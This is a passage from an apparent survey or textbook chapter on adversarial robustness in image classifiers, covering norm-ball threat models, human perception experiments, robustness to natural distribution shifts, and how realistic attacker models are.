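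A network can learn such excessive stability without losing clean accuracy because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains hardly any of the in-between shapes on which stability would be a mistake. Tramèr's group cite the number of pixels brighter than one half as an overly robust feature. It helps identify 8s in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 rarely affect it, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

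Photographs can be changed more before their meaning changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size was invisible. Images in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 are at most 6.09 from the original in ℓ2 distance, so the pineapple edit falls well outside that ball. They also cite one study where an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and another where changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images into other classes. At the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, attacks changed what people saw less of the time, but the people who labelled the attacked images in Bartoldson's study still found cases of it.

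### Why no radius is right for every image

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. If a network is robust only up to ε*, it may still fail on larger changes that preserve the meaning, such as the shifted edge. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must misclassify the image whose label has changed. A better distance would reduce this conflict. Under a perfect distance, every image of the same class would be closer to a given image than any image of another class.

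Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance, one labelled image per class would be enough to build a perfect classifier. To label a new picture of a cat, the classifier would measure the picture's distance to each stored image, and the stored cat would always be the nearest.

This proof rules out a perfect distance, but a useful test doesn't need one. Two photographs of cats can be far apart, as long as the images very close to each one still show cats. A practical test therefore needs a radius within which labels rarely change, which can be checked by asking people what they see.

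### Whether the perturbations affect people

A perturbation could leave a picture's label unchanged and still influence what people see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They computed ℓ∞ perturbations of 32/255 against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image as the eye does. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

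People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, so poorer image quality can't explain much of the difference. In another condition, both answer choices were wrong, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane, and participants chose the class the attack had targeted more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class.

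*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect in an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The attack raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. When another 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they misclassified 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. At 32/255, some perturbations may simply cover up useful details.

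Their main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels out of 255, with no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. In one experiment, the attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. About 390 people took part, and they chose the version favoured by the networks 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even with changes of 2 levels, they did so 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations favoured the same version as the other networks 85.3% of the time.

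The effect is real but tiny, and the question makes it easier to detect because the main content of the picture doesn't help people choose. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to label single images, even with perturbations of 16/255. The results support the assumption that small perturbations don't change how people label an image, but contradict the common belief that people don't respond to such perturbations at all.

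Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got a far larger effect by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of ordinary ones. They ran PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 30 on 224-pixel images, showed each image for 200 milliseconds and asked people to pick one of nine categories. About 90% of the time, people chose a category other than the original. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

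The results were similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing time explains little of the effect. Tsipras's group had already found that large perturbations made with a robust network can look like the target class to people, so it seems fairer to say that the attack changed what the picture shows than that it fooled the viewer. Gaziv and colleagues describe an ℓ2 norm of 30 as a low limit because random noise of that size doesn't disrupt people's perception and typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart. But 30 is about five times the greatest ℓ2 distance in the standard ℓ∞ ball, and equals an average change of about 20 levels per pixel value. A classifier that gave the same answer throughout a ball this large would often disagree with people.

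### Seeing that an image has changed

People may recognise a picture correctly and still notice that someone has altered it. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the change to be invisible, and whether an attacker needs it to be depends on the situation. But many papers justify their radius on the grounds that people can't see the perturbation, and that claim needs a separate test from whether people still recognise the picture.

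*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 pictures of birds had been altered. The pictures were 224 pixels square, and the participants had seen examples beforehand. They detected over 80% of changes at ℓ∞ 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but did poorly on smaller ones. People looking for changes of 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, can therefore usually see them in larger photographs.

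At a fixed radius, visibility also depends on the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images altered by four methods, all at ℓ∞ 16/255, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, 54% of those made by SSA-CWA and only about 30% of those made by each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these figures show only how the methods compare, not how often people would detect each one. In a separate test with both altered and clean images, people flagged 42% of the newer M-Attack's images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The 8/255 rate is about a third of the rate for the birds at the same radius, though the images and instructions also differed.

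### Equal norms, different perturbations

An ℓ1 limit allows even more kinds of change, because it restricts the total change but not how the attack distributes it. With a budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attack can turn four values from 0 to 1 or change 510 values by two levels each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. They tried three attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended network.

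In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest caps that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. The perturbation also spread over nearly three times as many values, by a measure that gives more weight to larger changes. The cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation instead lowered success by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not use the freed budget to change other values.

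Two of the results also show that the ordinary attacks can miss adversarial examples. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 67.25% of images with a cap of 4/255 but on only 63.5% without a cap. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some that work. The same happened on a CIFAR-100 network, by a smaller margin. Adversarially trained networks varied more in their response to a cap, so no single value suits every model.

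The choice of norm affects the shape of a perturbation. There are also norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. For example, the perturbation (8, −6, 0, 0) has size 14 in ℓ1, 11.2 in ℓ1.5 and 10 in ℓ2. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) compared values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four datasets. To make the attacks equally damaging, they chose the radius for each p that cut a network's accuracy to a third of its clean value.

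One study scored each perturbation for sparsity (how far the change is concentrated in a few values) and smoothness (how gradually it varies across the image). Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 in the ℓp norm gave the best balance, and the usual choices of 1 and 2 were seldom best. The scores come from formulas rather than human judgements, so the result shows how much the choice of p matters but not which perturbations people would find hardest to see.

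### Defending against larger sets

If one norm ball leaves out too much, a trainer can use several. For each training image, they compute an attack in every chosen norm, then train on all the attacked copies or only the most damaging one. Computing attacks in three norms takes about three times as much work as in one. This training protects against both concentrated and widespread changes, which a single ball can't guarantee. For a CIFAR-10 model that is robust throughout the ball on the left, the table shows the largest radius in each norm at which the model is certain to be robust.

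| Robust throughout | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball of 4 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.0013 |
| ℓ2 ball of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255, for example, guarantees robustness to ℓ2 attacks only within a sixteenth of the usual radius, because an ℓ2 attack may put its whole budget into one value. Real networks do better than these minimum guarantees but still lose a lot, as the 23.5-point drop in the *Auto-ART* tests showed. Training on several norms addresses this loss, but the image with the shifted edge is still outside all the balls.

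Another approach replaces the norm with a distance that is closer to human perception. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes how Laidlaw's group trained networks on attacks limited by LPIPS, a learned distance that compares how a neural network represents two images. This training also protected against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, changes of colour and small spatial distortions, none of which the networks had seen in training. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack was stronger than any of these, and that the set of images it could produce already contained a large part of theirs. The result shows that training on one broad set can cover several narrower ones, but it is weaker evidence about attacks outside that set.

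A learned distance also has disadvantages. Its radius has no simple meaning in pixels, and computing it requires another network, which may itself miss differences that people see. For example, a distance based only on a network's last hidden layer would be close to zero for the matched pairs of images that Ilyas's group made, although the images in each pair look different. Simpler formulas can fail too. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a horse and its slightly rotated copy. They also found that a portrait had a higher SSIM with a version showing another actor's face (0.95) than with a noisy copy of itself (0.87).

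Testers can also use attacks that the trainer didn't prepare for. Kang's group introduced the term "unforeseen attack" with a test set that included adversarial versions of snow, fog and JPEG compression, and Kaufmann's group continued this work in 2023. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) justifies such tests by arguing that any single, easily defined type of change is unlikely to cover what a deployed model will encounter. A varied test gives a better idea of a model's general robustness, but its average score depends on which attacks the designers include and how strong they make each one. Once people start training for these attacks, the test also no longer measures robustness to unforeseen ones.

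Dai and colleagues define the problem more strictly. An attack is unforeseen if its permitted set contains everything in the training set of perturbations and something more. They then limit how much worse a network can do on the larger set. Let V be the greatest distance between the features the network computes for any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. The average worst-case loss on the larger set exceeds that on the training set by at most

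ρ × σ × V,

where V covers the larger set, σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. With ρ = 1.4, σ = 2 and V = 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.28.

The trainer doesn't know the larger set and so can't measure V on it. Dai's group add a penalty for V on the training set, hoping that features which vary little there will also vary little on the larger set. If the features are linear in the pixels, V is proportional to the ℓ∞ radius, apart from the effect of clipping, so tripling the radius triples V. For an arbitrary network there may be no such relationship. If the training set contains only the clean image, V is zero there and can take any value elsewhere. In their experiments, adding the penalty to LPIPS training improved accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%. It also gave the best result at the time against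 a combination of ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and colour attacks.

### The case for keeping the norm ball

The norm ball's greatest advantage is that it labels altered images automatically. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes norms as a convenient way to apply the labels of known images to nearby ones. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produces five million attacked images, too many to check by hand. Tramèr's invariance-based examples took minutes each to compute and needed 40 people to label a few hundred. The ball's simple shape also makes projection and certification possible, and it lets two laboratories test different models under identical rules. Shirian's group criticise what an ℓ1 limit conceals, but they accept that norm limits make comparisons reproducible, and they keep the limit and add a second one.

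Goodfellow also gives a reason to prefer ℓ∞. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because they often resemble 7s. A 7 and a 9 were only 3.2 apart in ℓ2 but 0.996 apart in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 therefore contains perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4 without reaching any real digit of another class. However, the invariance-based examples show that the ball can still contain a readable 9 that isn't in the dataset.

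Carlini's group made the other main argument, that robustness to tiny changes is necessary even if it isn't enough. If a model has 74% robust accuracy in a small ball, its robust accuracy on any larger set that contains the ball can't exceed 74%. A low score therefore means a low score under any broader definition of similarity, but a high score leaves the rest of the larger set untested. This reasoning holds only where changes within the ball leave the correct label the same, and they don't always do so, even at the standard CIFAR-10 radius.

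## Testing whether the robustness carries over to natural variation

Most of the variation a camera in use encounters, such as rain, a new lens or an unusual viewpoint, lies outside the usual norm balls, and nobody chooses it to cause an error. Adversarial training might still help, since it makes networks rely less on fragile patterns. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary changes as separate properties. Only testing the same models for both can show how much one improves the other.

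### Chosen changes and chance changes

Suppose a model recognises every object from 19 of 20 camera angles. Its accuracy is 95% at a random angle but 0% if an attacker can pick the angle. Both tests draw on the same images and differ only in how an image is chosen. PGD and natural variation also differ in the set of possible images. PGD searches a small set for the worst image, while natural variation produces an image from a much larger set without an attacker choosing it, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

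Researchers measure natural variation with two sorts of test set. Some edit existing test images by formula, and others consist of new, unedited pictures.

| Test set | Edited? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C | Yes | test images with 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five severities |
| ImageNetV2 | No | new photographs, collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test set |
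| ObjectNet | No | objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | No | web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | No | frames from videos |
| ImageNet-R | No | paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that arises without editing. Test sets of edited images are easier to make and let a tester vary one kind of damage at a time, but they can substitute for real variation only if scores on them predict scores on unedited images.

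### Effective and relative robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a high score on a shifted test set may only reflect a good model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. Let acc₁(f) be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is a. The effective robustness of f is

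ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

If f′ is a version of f with some robustness technique added, its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on clean images and 64% on shifted ones, while an adversarially trained version scores 60% and 52%. The trained version loses 8 points under the shift, and the ordinary one loses 12. Suppose also that ordinary models with 60% clean accuracy score 47% on the shifted set. Then ρ = 52 − 47 = +5 points, but τ = 52 − 64 = −12 points. The adversarially trained model is more accurate on the shifted images than its clean accuracy would suggest, but it still makes more mistakes on them than the ordinary model does.

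The baseline β comes from a line fitted to ordinary models only. Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line. In the illustration, a line that fits is

log-odds(shifted) = 0.93 × log-odds(clean) − 0.50.

A clean accuracy of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, which the line maps to −0.12, or an expected accuracy of 47%. At 76% clean accuracy the line gives 64%, and at 90% it gives 82%. The expected loss shrinks from 13 points to 8 as clean accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, which is another reason not to compare models by their raw drops.

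### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. They list 78 ordinary models, 86 that use a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data, though these add up to only 194. Their main finding was that robustness to edited images brought little or no robustness to natural shifts.

The clean accuracy of ordinary models predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust. Label quality doesn't explain the lower scores on ImageNetV2, because people do about equally well on it and on the original test set.

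A comparison of three ResNet-50 networks shows the effect of adversarial training. The PGD column averages results over four attacks, all with small radii of at most 2/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average over corruptions | Average under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 | 41.6% | 21% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 | 32.4% | 60% |
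| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 | 23.9% | 47% |

The network trained at 4/255 nearly tripled its accuracy under attack, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by 1.3 points, too little to offset the almost 14 points of clean accuracy it lost. Its accuracy on corrupted images fell by nine points.

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between effective robustness on edited images and on natural ones, across all models except the ordinary ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

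| Natural test set | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A PGD score is practically useless for predicting a model's results on new photographs of the same classes. Scores on brightened or blurred images were among the better predictors, but these moderate correlations need careful interpretation because models trained on such images gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

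### Video frames and drawings

The high correlations in the last two rows come from a test that uses natural video frames but resembles an attack, because the differences between frames are small and only the worst result counts. The tester takes a central frame from a video and up to 20 of its nearest neighbours that people judge to be similar. The model passes only if it labels every frame correctly.

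On this test, norm-robust models were on average more accurate than the trend predicted, with a mean ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The ResNet-50 models among them had a smaller mean ρ, at 4.3 and 3.9 points. But norm-robust models were usually less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. For the ResNet-50 models, the mean τ was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. An ordinary ResNet-50 was therefore still the better choice for labelling the video frames, at least on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

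Results on ImageNet-R were more favourable. One PGD-trained network, which also had layers designed to remove noise from its internal features, reached a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of +5.7, a real gain on unedited images. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that robust networks respond more to edges and shapes, which drawings keep and which may matter more when the object's texture is missing. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures or on Google's 300 million images did better still, with a ρ of up to 29.1, but those collections may contain drawings.

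ImageNet-A needs a different baseline because its pictures were selected to make a ResNet-50 fail. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Progress on such a set can look dramatic simply because newer models make different mistakes from the model used to select the pictures.

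### More data or more varied data

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes and about 1.5 for networks trained on the Instagram pictures. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2, had a ρ of 1.1, meaning it lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images had a ρ of −0.2, so dataset size alone can't explain the gains.

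Taori and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity directly by training models on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from 1/2 to 1/32 of the images, and on fewer classes. Less data lowered accuracy on both test sets but left the models on the same trend line. These experiments only removed images at random from one source, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding images from a different source.

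Later work has mostly supported the view that the variety of training data matters more for robustness than the amount. CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions from the web, was unusually robust to natural shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that Fang's group traced this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Its attacks were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, rather than FGSM or PGD. The attack success rate, measured on images the model had first labelled correctly, fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. But models trained on larger datasets also tend to be larger. When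 the analysis separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.5. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, this adjustment reduces the predicted benefit of more data from 13.5 points to two.

That split is uncertain because the 36 models also differ in design and data quality. DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP models did worse than their dataset sizes would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poor web data.

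The study also has no equivalent of ρ. Counting only images that a model first got right removes some of an accurate model's advantage, but not all, since such a model is also more likely to get the altered copy right. The same problem affected earlier work on video, in which Gu's group found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and on colour changes. These fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 in the larger comparison by Taori and colleagues, which controlled for clean accuracy and used more carefully checked frames. Part of the benefit that Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to model size may likewise be due to higher clean accuracy.

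### Why noise gets easier and fog gets harder

Adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured this on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
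| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | +14.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

Only the loss on fog exceeds the nine-point loss on clean images. But at the most severe contrast setting, Ford's group had seen accuracy fall from 85.7% to 55.3%.

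Whether the adversarially trained network does better overall than the ordinary one depends on how the results are averaged. Mean corruption error, a common summary, divides a model's error rate on each corruption by an ordinary model's and averages the ratios. The ratio is 19.8/43.2 = 0.46 on glass blur and 27.4/10.0 = 2.7 on fog. Corruptions that ordinary models handle well therefore get more weight, and the adversarially trained network scores 8% worse than the ordinary one on this measure, although its average accuracy is higher.

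Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies representing gradual changes in brightness across the picture and high frequencies representing fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas random noise is spread evenly across frequencies and so adds relatively more fine detail. Blur mainly removes fine detail. Reducing contrast moves every pixel value towards the average, so the change has the same frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones. Fog is also mostly low-frequency.

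On this account, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on coarse structure. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one resisted high frequencies much better but was somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When noise was confined to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

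They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network that had no adversarial training. Accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur and fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast, much the same pattern as in the table. This is good evidence that frequency is part of the cause. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) still describes adversarially trained networks as sensitive to low-frequency noise.

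One of their own experiments shows that the explanation is incomplete. When they trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency were all that mattered, accuracy should have risen. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of the information in photographs.

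### Training at a smaller radius

Most tests of this kind use networks trained at the standard attack radius. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the radius and found that a much smaller one works better. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was about 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255. Clean accuracy at 1/255 was 93.3%, 1.8 points below the ordinary network's. At that radius τ is about +8 points, so adversarial training does improve accuracy on these corrupted images.

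The 8/255 result conflicts with the 3.7-point gain in the table above. Kireev and colleagues attribute differences from earlier work to a different network and training settings. The effect at the standard radius can evidently be either positive or negative.

Adversarial training with a small radius doesn't always help. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best ℓ∞ radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best ℓ2 radius raised it to 48.4%. Even on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell on the fog and contrast corruptions. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes, did better on both datasets, reaching 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 52.3% on the ImageNet classes. Combining AugMix with a form of adversarial training raised accuracy further.

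*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) combines ordinary image edits with worst-case search more directly. It picks several edits at random, then searches for the mixture that most increases the network's loss. With a new normalisation layer, it beat earlier methods by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 on ImageNet-C. The worst-case search from adversarial training seems worth keeping when it covers changes closer to those a camera might produce.

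### Rotations, shifts and other specific changes

Small rotations and shifts are useful to test because a tilted camera produces them by accident and an attacker can produce them on purpose. In 2019, Engstrom's group showed that leading classifiers are vulnerable to them.

Testing robustness to rotations and shifts doesn't require gradients. Only three numbers vary (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so a tester can combine, say, 31 angles with 49 shifts and run the model on all 1,519 versions of each image. The average accuracy over these versions estimates accuracy under accidental movement, and the share of images the model classifies correctly in every version estimates accuracy against an attacker limited to these versions.

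Training on rotated images did little to improve robustness to other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested six ResNet-18 networks trained on rotated images with code from Engstrom's group. The networks' ρ on ImageNetV2 ranged from −0.05 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary ResNet-18.

Other specific defences were just as narrow. When Taori and colleagues altered the colour saturation of images, a network trained on such changes lost only one point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, the first network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures partly covered by geometric masks. The networks coped with masks of new shapes and sizes, but not new colours.

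### Attacks on images that have already shifted

A deployed model may face an attacker and unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, at the same time. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this case by attacking images from shifted test sets. It evaluated 706 robust models on eight natural shifts and 15 corruptions, using an attack that gives similar results to AutoAttack but runs about 32 times faster. It also tested six unforeseen attacks on ordinary test images.

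On average, robust accuracy was lower under shift than on the original test set, by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Fog lowered the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models by 30 points and contrast changes lowered it by 32, in line with the frequency account. Some models had unexpected weaknesses, including one that lost 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, where the average loss was nine.

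The table gives four CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255. The shifted figures give equal weight to natural shifts and corruptions.

| Model | Clean, original | Clean, shifted | Robust, original | Robust, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's group, 2023 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Bai's group, 2023 | 95.2% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 43.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

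Li and colleagues conclude that returns are diminishing, because the more robust a model is on the original test set, the more points it loses on the shifted ones. As a proportion, however, the top model keeps more of its robust accuracy than the bottom one, 63% compared with 58%. Between these two models, each extra point on the original test set comes with about 0.7 extra points on the shifted ones. Improving a leaderboard score therefore still helps against the same attack on unfamiliar pictures.

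However, the robustness carries over only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues extend the trend to predict that existing methods can't exceed 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet pictures. Extra data, data augmentation and larger models gave little or no benefit beyond the trend. Robustness in one norm was also a poor predictor of robustness to attacks not limited by a norm.

These results don't contradict those of Taori and colleagues. A model's robust accuracy on familiar images predicts its robust accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but is a poor guide to whether it will label unfamiliar, unattacked images better than an ordinary model would. Testing that requires a comparison with an undefended model, and Li and colleagues compare robust models with each other.

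### Testing a deployed system

Someone deciding whether to use an adversarially trained model can adapt these methods as follows.

1. **Collect the shifts the system will meet.** For a road camera these might be other sites, night, rain, a replacement lens and next season's vehicles. Use unedited pictures, have people check the labels, and keep each condition separate. For the standard test set, use only the classes that also appear in the shifted set.
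2. **Don't build the set from the current model's failures.** That model would score zero by construction, as the ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-A, and any replacement would look like a large improvement.
3. **Add video if the system uses it.** Score the central frames alone, then count an image as correct only if the model also labels all the similar frames around it correctly.
4. **Fit the baseline on ordinary models.** Train several designs on the same data without any robustness technique and fit the line in log-odds. The models should cover the clean accuracy of the one under test. Training on random fractions of the data is a convenient way to get weaker ones, since on ImageNetV2 this left the trend unchanged.
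5. **Report ρ and τ for every shift**, with clean accuracy beside them. Calculate τ against the same design without the technique. For the final choice, also compare shifted accuracy with that of the best ordinary model available.
6. **Use corruptions to find weak points.** Report them one by one, with fog and contrast included, and leave out any that the model saw in training.
7. **If attackers are a concern, repeat the attack on the shifted images.** Robust accuracy on the original test set will probably be too optimistic.

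The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences being measured. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the gains on ImageNetV2. With 10,000 images, it is about one point.

Taori and colleagues call a technique useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. That is sensible for research, since any method that raises accuracy could produce a positive τ with a ρ of zero. A buyer has less reason to care where the improvement comes from and can accept a model with a positive τ alone. Adversarially trained models usually have a positive ρ and a negative τ on video, which is a reason to keep the ordinary model unless protection against attacks is worth the extra mistakes.

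## Comparing the attack with what real attackers do

An adversarially trained model resists PGD better but usually loses some accuracy on ordinary photographs. This trade-off makes sense as a security measure only if real attackers would use something like PGD. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found much the same rules for the attacker in more than fifty papers on defences, and concluded that most of this work studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem.

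### What the attacker may submit

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm ball. Real attackers often choose the image themselves and face different limits. Gilmer and colleagues describe five possibilities, from the strictest to the loosest:

| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a change that people can't detect | not the attacker | none found |
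| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that keeps the content | not the attacker | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person | the attacker | a disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | the attacker | spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | the attacker | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

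In the streaming example, software compares each upload with the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Pirates already crop videos and film television screens to get past such software.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect their images and train on them. Tests of robust accuracy assume the opposite order, in which the model is fixed first and the attacker responds to it.

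### The search for a case that needs invisible changes

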